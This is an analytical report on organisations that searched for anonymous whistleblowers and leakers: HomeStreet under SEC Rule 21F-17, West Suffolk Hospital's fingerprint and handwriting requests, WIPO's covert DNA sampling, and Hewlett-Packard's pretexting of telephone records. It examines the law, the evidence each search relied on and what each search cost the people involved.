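The SEC (2011) adopted Rule 21F-17 under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law that created awards for whistleblowers and banned retaliation against them. The rule, which took effect on 12 August 2011, forbids anyone to take "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation of securities law (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). Its one example is enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, except an agreement covering certain information about the legal representation of a client. The rule does not mention identifying an informant.

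*Whistleblower Protections* (2024), by the staff of the SEC's whistleblower office, explains that the rule applies to everyone, not only employers, and that only the SEC can bring a case under it. The staff also think that an attempt to impede someone from contacting the SEC may break the rule even if it fails. The SEC has not formally endorsed this guidance, but it acted on the same principle in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over its confidentiality agreements. The SEC conceded that it had no evidence of anyone being kept from contacting it, according to Daily Journal's *The SEC's recent enforcement actions confirm whistleblower protections*.

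Rule 21F-17 also covers people whom Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation does not protect. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2018, that ban has protected only people who report to the SEC, and they must now do so in writing before the retaliation happens. It does not protect an employee who has complained only to human resources, though the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may help. Rule 21F-17 protects that employee's ability to contact the SEC later.

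### Can a search impede anyone if it finds nobody?

A search may deter other employees from reporting to the SEC even if the company never identifies or dismisses anyone, because of what they learn from it. HomeStreet's treasury employee learned that senior executives wanted a name, and that at least one of them regarded a report to the SEC as something "done" to the company. Anyone who hears of this and is thinking of calling the SEC may expect to be questioned, and perhaps to lose a reference or a payment they are owed. They can't know in advance that the search will fail.

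A search for a whistleblower can also discourage other people from talking to the SEC. The agency needed witnesses as well as a first tip, and a witness who answered its questions freely might be mistaken for the tipster. The rule protects witnesses' conversations with the SEC too.

It is hard to prove that any of this happened. The SEC knew of no current or former HomeStreet employee who had failed to talk to it about the accounting. That proves little, because people who decide to keep quiet rarely tell the regulator so. But without a known case, the argument rests on a prediction about how employees behave.

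SEC commissioner Hester Peirce made the best case for a narrower reading in a later dispute. In *Statement in the Matter of David Hansen* (2022), she argued that to impede means to obstruct or hinder, and that the SEC has to explain how a particular act hindered someone. She was not discussing HomeStreet, but under her test it seems doubtful that the executives' questions were a violation, because the treasury employee could have left his exit interview and telephoned the SEC. If every action that makes an employee nervous counts as impeding, the rule might also prohibit companies' ordinary precautions, a worry Peirce raised about limits on access to data.

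The suggestion about legal costs is harder to defend even on that reading. Peirce's definition of "impede" includes putting obstacles in someone's way, and the prospect of paying for their own lawyer because they spoke to the SEC is a substantial obstacle for an employee. She also accepted that the accused man's conduct might have broken the rule if he had known about a tip to the SEC. HomeStreet did not know of a tip, but it suspected there was one and asked its staff about it.

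The broad argument is persuasive if limited to searches that would make a reasonable employee expect to suffer for reporting. Senior executives at HomeStreet questioned two people who had already complained internally, and accompanied the questions with a remark that treated the report as harm to the company. That is enough to discourage people from reporting, though a single question from a colleague with no power over them probably would not be.

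### Which act broke the rule

The SEC expressly charged HomeStreet over the search, finding that the bank had acted to impede people "by taking actions to determine the identity" of a suspected informant. It included the suggestion about legal costs among those actions, so the order does not settle whether the questions alone would have been a violation.

The SEC also objected to severance agreements that HomeStreet had used at least twice in April 2016, a year after the search began. They allowed departing employees to speak to government agencies but required them to give up any money they might receive for it, including SEC awards. The SEC charged a single violation of Rule 21F-17 for all of this conduct. It had been bringing cases over similar contract terms since 2015, but there was no similar series of cases about questions like those HomeStreet asked in its search. SEC staff later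 cited HomeStreet in public guidance as an example of limits on awards and did not mention the search.

The $500,000 penalty covered both the accounting violations and the search, and the SEC did not say how much was for each. Van Amen paid $20,000 for his part in the accounting violations only. In this case, the SEC did not charge the executives who had asked the questions or the lawyer who had raised the issue of costs. It also did not charge HomeStreet with retaliation. Executive A had given notice before the SEC's request, so he did not decide to leave because of the search.

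HomeStreet had changed its severance agreements in October 2016. In the settlement, it agreed to tell former employees who had signed them that they could report to the SEC and collect awards. The settlement did not require HomeStreet to report future searches, a requirement Barclays later faced.

Jina Choi, who ran the SEC's San Francisco office, said that companies miss the point when they look for a whistleblower instead of finding out whether anyone broke the law. Her criticism is slightly unfair to HomeStreet, which investigated and disclosed the errors before it started looking for an informant. Governance Intelligence's *SEC has been actively enforcing whistleblower protection rules* quotes a statement in which HomeStreet's chief executive, Mark Mason, called them "mere accounting errors". If they were, the company had little to gain from knowing who had reported them.

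### Later cases under the rule

As of mid-2026, no later SEC case appears to have charged a search for an unknown informant as a violation. SEC staff list 34 cases of impeding reports to the agency between April 2015 and January 2025, and many concern agreements or written policies. In one of the few about conduct, the SEC accused Kenneth Crumbley, a company president, of threatening during an investigation to fire employees who spoke to the agency.

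Peirce dissented in the case that comes closest to a search. In that case, the SEC (2022) settled charges against David Hansen, a co-founder of NS8, a Las Vegas company that sold fraud-prevention software. In August 2019 an employee who had already sent the SEC a tip told Hansen that NS8 was overstating its number of paying customers. The employee also threatened to tell customers and investors. Hansen and the chief executive restricted the employee's access to company systems. Hansen also got into the employee's work laptop and left it, with the password, in the chief executive's office. Someone then used passwords saved on the laptop to open the employee's personal accounts, including Hotmail, Dropbox and Facebook. The chief executive fired the employee that week.

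Private email could have shown whom the employee had told, but Hansen and the chief executive, Adam Rogas, already knew who had complained. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses SEC Enforcement Action Highlighting Whistleblower-Related Rules* (2022) points out that the SEC implied, but did not find, that Hansen, Rogas or someone acting for them had opened the accounts. The SEC later added charges of impeding and retaliation to its lawsuit against Rogas.

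In May 2026 the SEC brought its first case under the rule since Paul Atkins became its chair, according to Troutman's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026). The shoe retailer Foot Locker paid $148,000 because about 148 departing employees had signed agreements giving up whistleblower awards. The SEC did not need to show that the clause had deterred anyone from reporting. The case again concerned a contract, which the SEC can read for itself. Searches for whistleblowers are harder to detect, because the SEC usually learns of one only if someone who was questioned reports it.

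## Fingerprints, handwriting and DNA: West Suffolk Hospital and the World Intellectual Property Organization

HomeStreet's executives asked people whether they were the informant, and an informant could lie. Searches at two other organizations used physical traces, which don't depend on an honest answer, but neither search identified an author. In 2019 West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust, the public body that runs a hospital in eastern England, asked seven people for fingerprints and handwriting samples to find out who had written to a dead patient's husband. More than a decade earlier, somebody at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, had taken belongings from staff so that their DNA could be compared with traces of an anonymous writer.

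The hospital's search is much better documented than the World Intellectual Property Organization's. Christine Outram, an experienced health service leader, carried out the review for the National Health Service (NHS). *West Suffolk Review* (Outram, 2021) draws on interviews with more than 45 people, including all seven suspects, and refers to staff by letters and job titles. It came out on 9 December 2021 (NHS England, *West Suffolk Review published*, 2021).

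### The letter to the widower

In July 2018 Susan Warby had emergency surgery at West Suffolk Hospital. Staff connected dextrose instead of saline to a line in her artery, and nobody noticed until the following evening. She died in intensive care on 30 August. On 19 October her husband Jon received a typed letter signed "Operating Theatre Staff" in a hand-addressed envelope. The writers blamed a consultant anaesthetist for the fluid error, claimed that he had once injected himself with drugs while in charge of a patient, and urged Jon Warby to ask questions about a cover-up.

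They were right about the injection. In November 2017 the anaesthetist, whom Outram calls Dr A, injected a painkiller and magnesium into his own vein for back pain while responsible for an unconscious patient. Nobody formally reported it until March 2018. The medical director and the director of workforce then let him carry on working without restrictions, despite objections from several senior anaesthetists that Outram thought were justified. But Dr A had not caused the fluid error, as the coroner's inquest later confirmed.

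Warby took the letter to the police, who found fingerprints on the envelope but opened no criminal investigation. The trust learned of the letter only in December, when a senior nurse phoned Warby about the report on his wife's care.

### The breach of confidentiality

The trust had a respectable reason to investigate, because a patient's address is confidential and whoever wrote to Warby might have taken the address from his wife's records. The executives also pointed to the distress the letter had caused, and Outram met nobody at the hospital who defended sending it. She accepted that the trust had to look into a possible data breach.

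She answered that this covered only half of the problem. At a meeting on 21 December 2018, managers noted the allegation about the anaesthetist and the possible breach as two lines of enquiry. The executives did not pursue the first, because they believed they had already dealt with both the injection and the fluid error. They thought this left malice as the only explanation for the letter. The chief executive told Outram it would be very difficult to explain the malice without knowing whose it was. Jes Staley had reasoned in much the same way at Barclays.

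Outram thought it more likely that the writers honestly believed in a cover-up. The trust had rightly kept Dr A's disciplinary process confidential, and theatre staff probably did not know that the hospital had told the family about the fluid error. The trust could have answered much of the letter, whoever wrote it, by telling theatre staff that it had investigated the error and that a coroner would examine it too.

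In March 2019 the staff who had examined the records for the breach investigation reported that they could not identify the person responsible. Outram observed that many NHS organizations might have stopped there, but the trust passed the matter to human resources.

### From 201 people to seven

The hospital's systems recorded more than 26,000 accesses to Susan Warby's records between her admission and the end of October, and showed that 201 people had opened the section containing her address. The trust cut this list to 131 by a method that nobody could later explain to Outram. On 28 January 2019 it emailed all 131 to ask why they had looked. Most had been treating her, and some doctors were incredulous at being asked.

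The log was a poor place to start because the address also appeared on paper notes and sticky labels around the intensive care unit, and computers in the operating theatres had a shared login. Anyone planning an anonymous letter also had reason to avoid using their own account. The staff who ran the search knew it could not produce a complete list and assumed their directors knew this too.

The chief operating officer and the director of workforce went ahead anyway. The trust later gave three grounds for keeping someone on the list:

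- The person knew all about the matters raised in the letter.
- The person had no valid reason to open the file.
- Somebody else had named the person to explain why they had opened it.

The third ground came from a medical secretary, who suggested she might have opened the file for one of two clinicians. Both clinicians disputed this, and all three came under suspicion.

Five of the final seven were consultant anaesthetists, and all five had given a legitimate reason for opening the records. Four of them had previously raised concerns about Dr A. The first ground explains much of this. Several witnesses told Outram that almost everyone in anaesthetics and the theatres had heard something about the injection. The executives could be sure that these doctors knew because they had complained about it, and those open complaints made them suspects. In a letter to NHS England in September 2019,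 the chief executive described the suspects as people who had opened the records without a clear reason or "with a known agenda against" Dr A.

The postmark was more useful than the log because it showed that the letter was posted in Peterborough on 15 October 2018, when one of the consultants was overseas on compassionate leave and another was confined to bed after surgery. Somebody else could have posted it for them, but the trust accepted their alibis and released both from the investigation, though only in August 2019, months after interviewing them. Nobody had told the manager who conducted the interviews about either alibi.

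### Refusing to give fingerprints

Outram traced the idea of using fingerprints and handwriting to the chief operating officer and the director of workforce, the directors leading the investigation. By March 2019, the written instructions for the next stage included it. If nobody confessed, the investigator was to ask for consent to both. The investigator was the deputy chief operating officer, who had no forensic experience and received no training.

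On 11 March the medical director, with the director of workforce beside him, telephoned Practitioner Performance Advice, an NHS service that advises employers about doctors. He said that the seven had opened the records for no clear reason, which was untrue of all five doctors. The director of workforce knew it was untrue. The medical director told Outram that he had not known, and that he had repeated what she asked him to say. The adviser suggested getting legal advice on whether fingerprinting was justified when the police did not think anyone had broken the law. The trust did so and understood from the advice that fingerprinting was a known technique, which did not establish that a hospital should use it on its doctors.

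One consultant agreed to give fingerprints, and the trust ruled that consultant out when they did not match those on the envelope. The other six suspects refused. In early August the chief operating officer wrote to ask them why, saying the trust needed their reasons for a data protection assessment. She warned that giving no reason, or an inadequate one, "could be evidence which implicates you". The warning applied to failing to explain the refusal, but the trust would decide which explanations were adequate. Outram took the letter to mean that the trust was willing to hold the refusal itself against them.

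The refusals were almost worthless as evidence. If exactly one of the seven wrote the letter, and that person was among the six who refused, then five of the six innocent people refused too. A refusal therefore raised the chance that a particular suspect was the author only from one in seven to one in six. If the author was not among the seven, the refusals were no help in identifying the author. Innocent people also had sensible reasons to refuse. For example, if the envelope came from a shared supply, anyone who reached into the box might have left a print on it.

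The British Medical Association, the doctors' union, objected that this was not a criminal investigation and that the letter was intimidating. The chief operating officer replied on 16 August that the trust had no other way to gather evidence. By late September, after a staff backlash, the trust had stopped seeking fingerprints. Outram asked repeatedly whether any NHS body had ever requested fingerprints from staff in a non-criminal case, and found no example.

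### Two words on an envelope

The trust began comparing handwriting before it asked anyone for a sample. In January 2019, while the search of the records was still under way, the director of workforce noticed that the writing on Warby's envelope resembled that on one she had kept from the previous summer. The earlier envelope had held a petition about junior doctors' pay started by one of the anaesthetists. Outram calls the anaesthetist Dr C, and Patient Safety Learning's *NHS whistleblower in West Suffolk will ‘never be the same again’* names her as Patricia Mills. She had been among the most persistent critics of how the trust handled Dr A.

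The trust sent a handwriting expert the petition envelope, which bore only the director's two-word name, and a photograph of Warby's envelope. Outram writes in her summary that the expert found the sample insufficient for analysis, but in her detailed chapter she reports that he found "moderate evidence" that one person had written both, while stressing how little he had to compare. The director told Outram that she had not known whose writing it was, yet she then obtained a scan of Mills's handwriting, and no one else's, to send to the expert. A governance manager warned that singling out one person could reflect badly on the trust, and the scan was not sent.

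At the end of August the trust sent samples from five people, including two consultants it had already released. The expert concluded that Mills was "more likely than not" to have addressed the envelope. This was the fourth of five levels on his scale, below conclusive, very strong and strong evidence. The trust had not told him that the five came from a list of 131. If his phrase meant a 50% chance among five equally likely people, the same resemblance would mean about a 3% chance among 131 equally likely people. Outram pointed out that some of the others might have matched equally well, but nobody tested them.

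Mills hired her own expert, who asked her for new samples and concluded without qualification that the handwriting on the envelope was not hers. An outside investigator working for the trust preferred the first expert's conclusion, partly because Mills had written the new samples for the test. That concern was reasonable, since people can alter their handwriting when they know why it is wanted, but it did not make the first expert's finding any stronger. The investigator also treated Mills's persistence about the injection as evidence that she wrote the letter, although several colleagues shared her view.

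Outram did not try to identify the author, but she concluded that all the evidence she had seen suggested it was not Mills. Some of that evidence is weaker than she makes it sound. For instance, she notes that Mills did not open the records after the patient died, but by her own account anyone could have found the address without leaving a trace. The timing is more persuasive. On 12 October 2018, three days before the author posted the letter, Mills met two members of the trust's board to discuss her concerns, and they took her seriously, so she had little reason to write anonymously to a widower that week.

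### What the search cost

Mills was already in trouble before the trust knew about the letter. In July 2018 she had written in confidence to the trust's chair about Dr A. The chair forwarded the email to the chief executive, who called Mills to a meeting and confronted her with complaints about her own conduct. This eventually led to a formal disciplinary investigation in March 2019. On 24 September 2019 the trust added the letter to the allegations against her.

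She was off work with stress for about nine months in all. The chief operating officer pressed her to attend interviews earlier than the trust's own occupational health doctors advised. The outside investigator interviewed all 25 witnesses the trust put forward but only six of the 19 Mills proposed, and those six by telephone. The trust dropped the case about 20 months after it began. Outram found that the process lacked "fairness, balance, and compassion" and risked victimizing Mills for raising concerns.

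The other suspects waited months to learn whether the trust believed them. One told Outram that they had feared being framed and had put their house on the market. Six of the seven were still distressed or angry more than a year later. At a meeting of the hospital's doctors on 10 September 2019, another suspect described her treatment, and many consultants then gave their own accounts of being ignored or bullied. The minutes record a general feeling that speaking out would only bring trouble.

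Two staff members took their concerns outside the trust. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects English hospitals, learned of the search before it inspected the trust that autumn. In January 2020 it cut the trust's rating from "outstanding" to "requires improvement" and criticized the style of executive leadership. The chief executive, Stephen Dunn, announced his departure before the review was published, according to BBC News' *West Suffolk Hospital*, and the chair, Sheila Childerhouse, resigned after it was published, according to Bury Mercury's *West Suffolk Hospital trust chair resigns*. In West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust's *Response to independent review findings*, the interim chief executive took full responsibility for the failings and apologized to the staff and families affected.

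Outram called the attempt to find the author disproportionate and the use of fingerprints and handwriting "extremely ill-judged". She also wrote that it is virtually impossible for an NHS organization to identify an anonymous letter writer reliably. One badly run search cannot establish that, because a better one might have worked. Her argument that such a search discourages other staff from speaking up is stronger, because it would hold even if the trust had found the right person.

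Outram did not count the letter as a case under the NHS's Freedom to Speak Up policy, which protects staff who raise concerns, because the writers had gone to a patient's family instead of an NHS body. She still thought that hunting for them went against the spirit of the policy. The National Guardian's Office's *Response to West Suffolk Review* (2021) supports a generous reading of the policy. The office, which promotes speaking up in English healthcare, asked organizations to honour the principles "wherever, however and whoever they speak up to".

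### The DNA samples at WIPO

There was no comparable public inquiry into the events at WIPO. United Nations investigators wrote a report, but the organization kept the full text confidential for months after they finished. Much of the public account comes from summaries, press reports and the accusers.

The anonymous letters accused Francis Gurry, then WIPO's second most senior official, of financial impropriety, according to WIPR (2014), a trade publication on intellectual property. Gurry was running for director general at the time. According to Intellectual Property Watch's *WIPO member states seek details of UN investigation on alleged misconduct* (2016), the investigators examined an allegation that in late 2007 someone took personal items carrying the DNA of three staff members, without their consent, and gave the items to the Swiss police for testing. WIPR instead dates the events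 to 2008, and Intellectual Property Watch's *Gurry speaks on allegations for first time as WIPO members discussion actions* (2016) mentions two employees rather than three.

The tests were inconclusive, and the results are public only because a hospital accidentally released a copy of the report. According to Fox News' *Top American official charges U.N. patent organization chief with serious violations*, the covert sampling took place months before the police carried out formal checks. One of the employees filed a criminal complaint in 2009 and a case at an international employment tribunal the following year.

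The accusation against Gurry himself became prominent in 2014, as he sought re-election as director general. Miranda Brown, his former adviser, made it in a tribunal complaint that February. In April James Pooley, an American patent lawyer and one of Gurry's deputies, filed a formal report of misconduct. His central charge, according to Fox News' *Patent scandal UN asked to investigate top official*, was that Gurry had directed security officers to break into colleagues' offices and collect DNA to identify the letter writers. Pooley asked the member states to suspend Gurry pending an independent investigation if Gurry did not answer the charges. Fox News' *Patent scandal secret probe of top UN official completed* reported that Gurry called them "without foundation".

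Pooley's case was circumstantial. The letters were about Gurry, which gave Gurry a motive, and one of the samples in the laboratory report came from a WIPO security officer with ties to him. Pooley argued that one could easily infer that Gurry had given the order. But the officer's sample may have an innocent explanation. Laboratories often test people who have handled an item so that they can discount any DNA those people left on it. If that is why the sample was there, it links the officer to the handling of the evidence but doesn't show who sent him. Gurry's motive doesn't show that he gave the order either, because a subordinate might have acted to please or protect him without being asked.

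### What the investigators settled, and what immunity left

An inquiry outside WIPO was slow to begin. Techdirt's *Remember That Report About WIPO Misconduct That WIPO Tried To Censor* (2014) criticized WIPO's internal oversight division for deciding to conduct a preliminary investigation itself despite concerns about a conflict of interest. The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services, based in New York, did not receive the request to investigate until 29 April 2015, a year after Pooley's report. Its final report arrived more than eight years after the first samples were taken. The chair of WIPO's Coordination Committee, a body of member states that handles staff matters, told members that it had arrived on 15 March 2016, according to WIPO's record of the meeting.

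The summary of that report indicated that the investigators had cleared Gurry of the DNA allegation. Their finding deserves more weight than Pooley's inference, because they had investigated and he was arguing from motive. But clearing Gurry could mean either that they established he had no part in it or that they lacked proof that he did. It also does not identify who gave the order. Fox News' *Autocratic UN agency head broke rules with sensitive cybersecurity contract award* reported that the investigators did criticize Gurry over a separate matter, the award of a cybersecurity contract.

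WIPO (2016) announced that its member states had closed the matter on 7 October 2016 with no further action. They also agreed to continue reviewing the organization's whistleblower policy and internal oversight.

WIPO's legal immunity limited the employees' options. An international organization such as WIPO is generally immune from the courts of the country where it sits, and its officials are immune for official acts unless the organization waives that immunity. Local police normally cannot enter its premises without its permission. An employee who wanted compensation from WIPO therefore had to go through internal appeals and then to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which can overturn decisions about staff and award damages but cannot convict anyone of theft.

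Immunity might not have protected the person who secretly took a colleague's belongings, since that is unlikely to count as an official duty. But a Swiss prosecutor would still have needed WIPO's cooperation to identify that person. It is unclear how much this, rather than thin evidence, affected the 2009 complaint. Pooley alleged that Gurry, by then director general, suddenly transferred the woman who had brought the complaint. West Suffolk staff could take their concerns about executives to a national inspectorate, while the equivalent step at WIPO was to persuade the governments that had elected Gurry.

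### Consent and what a match would prove

The West Suffolk doctors could not consent freely, given what the trust threatened to infer from a refusal. But because the trust asked them, they could refuse, call their union and tell their colleagues, and the resulting opposition ended the fingerprinting. The WIPO employees could do none of this because they did not know their DNA was being collected.

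Collecting DNA secretly also weakens the evidence. When someone gives a sample in front of a witness, the laboratory knows whose it is. An object taken from an office may carry the DNA of a visitor, a cleaner or the person who took it, so the investigator has to assume that the DNA found is the owner's and can't check without asking the owner.

Even a perfect match would have proved less than the searchers wanted.

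| Trace | What a match suggests | How an innocent person could match | Why a failure to match clears nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint on an envelope | This person touched it | They handled the stationery before the author did | The author wore gloves or left only smudges |
| DNA on a letter | Their cells reached the paper | They touched it, or shared an object with someone who did | The author left too little DNA to test |
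| Handwriting on an envelope | They probably wrote the address | Their writing resembles the author's, or they addressed it for a colleague | Someone else addressed it |

DNA from a licked stamp or envelope flap is harder to explain away than DNA on the outside, but it still comes from whoever sealed the envelope, who may not have written the letter. The West Suffolk letter was typed, and its writers called themselves "we". Handwriting could at best have identified the person who addressed the envelope, who might have been one of several authors or not an author at all. For the same reason, the trust had no firm basis for clearing the consultant whose fingerprints did not match.

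That consultant was still better off than the six who refused, because the trust in effect would believe only those who gave a fingerprint. But an innocent person who gave one risked an accidental match, and if one person wrote the letter, at least six of the seven suspects did not write it. The WIPO employees had no such chance to clear themselves. Someone had taken their DNA to find out whether they wrote the letters, and the result was inconclusive, so they could not use it to show that they hadn't.

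## Hewlett-Packard and the directors' telephone records, 2005–2006

In 2005 and 2006 Hewlett-Packard (HP), the Californian computer company, tried to find out who was telling reporters what its board discussed. Unlike West Suffolk Hospital and WIPO, HP identified the source, a director named George Keyworth. He was a leaker rather than a whistleblower, because he was passing on board business and not reporting wrongdoing. But HP's contractors identified him partly by lying to telephone companies, and by the end of 2006 HP had lost its chairman and its general counsel and had agreed to pay California $14.5 million.

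Most of the detail comes from the House Energy and Commerce Committee's hearing of 28 September 2006, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006). The first ten witnesses refused to answer questions, citing their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The account therefore rests on the testimony of three others, each with a reputation to protect, and on emails and notes that committee members read aloud.

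### From the boardroom to the subcontractors

HP first asked its directors about the leaks. In January 2005 Larry Sonsini, a prominent Silicon Valley lawyer who advised the board, spoke to each of them. Nobody confessed, and Keyworth denied being the source.

Patricia Dunn became non-executive chairman soon afterwards. In that role she ran board meetings but had no staff and managed nobody. She told Congress that seven of the nine directors had asked her, one by one, to deal with the leaks. The board never voted on an investigation.

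Dunn went to the finance chief, who was also acting chief executive. He sent her to the head of security, who sent her to Ronald DeLia, a private investigator in Massachusetts. DeLia had worked almost exclusively for HP for eight or nine years. He ordered telephone records from a firm called Action Research Group, which bought them from subcontractors such as Eye in the Sky Investigations. Dunn spoke to DeLia directly a few times, but HP's managers had little contact with the people who called the telephone companies.

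This first search ran from April to August 2005 and failed. A second began in January 2006 after the technology news site CNET published another leak. Dunn suggested hiring Kroll, an outside investigations firm. HP's general counsel, Ann Baskins, preferred Kevin Hunsaker, a company lawyer who ran ethics investigations, and Hunsaker kept DeLia on. Joe Barton, the committee's chairman, understood that HP had put a lawyer in charge so that attorney-client privilege would keep the investigation confidential.

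### How call records point to a source

Call records list the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what anyone said. Someone with the records of a reporter, or of her possible sources, can look for calls between them shortly before an article appeared.

HP could lawfully examine some records itself. Fred Adler, a computer security investigator at HP, said that employees agree to let the company inspect data on its network, including records of calls on company telephones. That agreement did not cover directors' home lines or reporters' mobiles, so DeLia's contractors used pretexting to get those records. Baskins's handwritten notes from June 2005 describe calling the carriers to "use pretext to extract info, i.e., I didn't make the call". The caller apparently posed as a customer disputing a charge, which gives an operator a reason to read out the bill.

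Representative Edward Markey counted seven directors, nine reporters, two employees and various relatives among the targets. One subcontractor sent records for Keyworth's wife and the couple's landline and fax machine to Action Research Group. Another sent three pages covering a month of calls by Dawn Kawamoto, a CNET reporter. The contractors presumably wanted relatives' records because a careful source might borrow a spouse's phone.

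Call records can easily mislead when directors have ordinary reasons to talk to the press. Suppose one of ten directors is the source and called the reporter, and each of the other nine had a 20% chance of speaking to her by phone that month about something else. The records would show calls with the source and, on average, about two innocent colleagues. Checking only the two days before publication would remove most of the unrelated calls, but it would miss a source who called a week earlier or met the reporter for lunch.

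Taking a reporter's phone records also exposes people who have nothing to do with the leak. An HP employee who had called Kawamoto that month about a dangerous product would have been on the same three pages as anyone leaking from the boardroom.

### The tracer and the surveillance

By February 2006 the investigators suspected Keyworth and wanted to catch him in contact with Kawamoto. Posing as a disgruntled HP employee called Jacob, they wrote to her from an untraceable Hotmail account. They then sent her an attachment containing a tracer, hoping she would forward it to Keyworth.

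A typical email tracer makes the recipient's computer fetch an item from a server when someone opens the message or file. The server records the time and the computer's internet address. If Kawamoto had forwarded the attachment and Keyworth had opened it, the investigators might have seen a second address and connected it to him. But an editor or another source could have opened the file, so a second address alone would have been weak evidence that Keyworth was the leaker.

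The tracer was Adler's idea. He told the committee that he had used the technique perhaps one or two dozen times, including to find stolen goods, but never to find a leaker. He still thought it was lawful because, unlike a wiretap, it did not intercept anyone's communications. Sonsini thought it was wrong because it invaded privacy.

HP also had people followed. A slide presentation dated 2 February 2006 recorded surveillance at a speech Keyworth had given in Colorado two days earlier. It also listed preparations to search suspects' rubbish and a study of whether to place undercover clerical workers in the San Francisco offices of CNET and *The Wall Street Journal*. HP only considered using undercover workers, and it is unclear whether anyone searched the rubbish. Representative Jan Schakowsky said that investigators had watched Keyworth's wife in a restaurant.

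According to Dunn, the investigators had already settled on Keyworth as their suspect when they used surveillance to check whether he was talking to a reporter. The surveillance could support their theory about him, but it could not show whether another director was also leaking.

### Who asked whether it was lawful

Several people did ask. Until August 2006 every answer came from someone involved in the search or responsible for it.

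| When, in 2006 | Who asked | Who answered | The answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Hunsaker | Anthony Gentilucci, HP's investigations manager | It was "on the edge but above board" |
| February | Adler and Vincent Nye, HP investigators | Company lawyers, through Adler's manager | At least two lawyers had found everything lawful |
| April | Sonsini | Baskins | HP had taken expert and legal advice |
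| June | Tom Perkins, a former director, through Sonsini | Baskins and Hunsaker | It was within legal limits |
| August | The board | Sonsini's law firm | The firm could not confirm that it was lawful |

In the January exchange, Gentilucci said that DeLia's investigators called operators "under some ruse" and that an operator who gave out the records would be the one liable. Hunsaker, the lawyer responsible for the company's ethics, replied, "I shouldn't have asked."

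About a week later Nye sent Gentilucci a message calling the method "unethical at the least, and probably illegal", and asked him to stop it immediately and disregard whatever it had produced. Gentilucci did not stop it. Nye and Adler then went to Adler's manager, a former law enforcement officer, who raised their concerns with Gentilucci and Hunsaker and came back with the lawyers' assurance. Adler suggested that complaining to executives above Hunsaker would have been pointless, because they would have referred the complaint back down.

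The subcommittee's chairman, Ed Whitfield, said his staff had found only one legal opinion behind these assurances. It came from DeLia's own lawyer, and a law clerk had written it. Dunn said there was also a memo that HP had not handed over. If Whitfield was right, the assurances from Hunsaker, Baskins and later Sonsini were hardly stronger together than any one of them alone, because they all depended on the word of DeLia, who was selling the records.

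Sonsini read the investigators' draft report in April and noticed a footnote calling the method lawful. He asked Baskins about it, accepted her answer and did nothing more, since the board had asked him only what to do about Keyworth. In June he asked Baskins and Hunsaker for written accounts, then emailed Perkins that the process appeared to have been "well done and within legal limits". He also passed on their false claim that nobody had tried to get the outside directors' telephone records. A week before that email, the FBI had told a congressional subcommittee that there were "compelling reasons" to believe such pretexting broke federal law. Sonsini later told the same subcommittee that he had been relaying what HP's lawyers said, not giving a legal opinion.

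His firm reached a different conclusion in its own investigation in August. It advised that pretexting was not generally unlawful outside the financial sector, but that it could not vouch for what HP's contractors had done. California already had a law against using impersonation to get billing records from a public utility, which Whitfield understood to include telephone companies. Sonsini agreed that the law might well have covered the contractors' methods. So the law was probably less obscure than HP's witnesses suggested, at least in California, where HP had its headquarters.

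### What happened to the source and the searchers

The chairman of the board's audit committee presented the findings to the directors on 18 May 2006. According to Dunn, the investigators had counted ten leaks over a couple of years and attributed seven to Keyworth, who later confessed to them. They did not identify a source for the other three. Keyworth reportedly asked the board, "Why didn't you just ask?" The question was fair about the latest leak, but Keyworth had denied being the source when Sonsini asked him in 2005.

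According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings, Making Findings, and Imposing a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2007), the directors then deliberated for about 90 minutes and voted by secret ballot to ask Keyworth to resign, which he refused to do that day. Perkins, who thought he and Dunn had agreed to settle the matter privately with whoever was responsible, resigned and walked out. iTnews' *HP settles with SEC over pretexting scandal* links his departure to the investigation's methods, but the SEC found that he had objected to naming the source before the full board and asking that person to leave. Dunn likewise testified that nobody at the meeting questioned how HP had got its evidence.

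Perkins began asking about the methods afterwards, and his questions led to the August inquiry. On 6 September, HP publicly admitted that it had used telephone records obtained by pretexting. By the time of the hearing, Dunn, two other directors and at least three senior executives had lost their positions over the affair, according to *Fingers point elsewhere in hearing on HP scandal* (Gordon, 2006). Baskins resigned on the morning of the hearing.

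The SEC found that HP should have told investors why Perkins resigned, and ordered it not to break the disclosure rules again. It imposed no fine and did not rule on the pretexting.

In October 2006 California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, filed criminal charges against five people over the leak investigation, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *State files charges in HP private investigation case* (2006) reported. The complaint listed reporters whose records the investigators had obtained, and the father of one of them. Dunn was among the five, according to Martell, a journalist who covered the case. A judge dismissed the charges against her in March 2007. Hunsaker, DeLia and a manager at Action Research Group had theirs dismissed in return for community service. The fifth, Bryan Wagner, a subcontractor, pleaded guilty to federal charges of conspiracy and identity theft.

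HP settled the state's civil lawsuit for $14.5 million on 7 December 2006. Of that, $13.5 million went to a fund for investigating privacy and intellectual property violations, according to CBS News' *Hewlett-Packard To Pay $14.5M Settlement*. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in ‘pretexting’ scandal* (2006) puts the civil penalties at $650,000 and the state's costs at $350,000. The penalties were therefore less than 5% of the total. HP also promised five years of governance reforms, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

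The House committee had approved a bill against pretexting for telephone records in March 2006, but the House leadership pulled it from the schedule without explanation. After the scandal, Congress passed a different bill, the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act, which President George W. Bush signed in January 2007. It made obtaining telephone records by fraud a federal crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. It also covers people who buy or receive records when they know, or have reason to know, that someone got them by fraud, so a company that hires a contractor to get records can also be liable.

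### Dunn's defence

Dunn defended the purpose of the search and her part in it. She argued that leaks destroy trust between directors, give some investors an unfair advantage and can expose a company to sanctions. The January 2006 leak also concerned another listed company, CSC, and she said it might have moved CSC's share price by as much as 8%. Representative Tammy Baldwin thought the leaked information was "rather benign" but accepted that it was confidential. HP had a good reason to look for the source, and it had already tried asking who it was.

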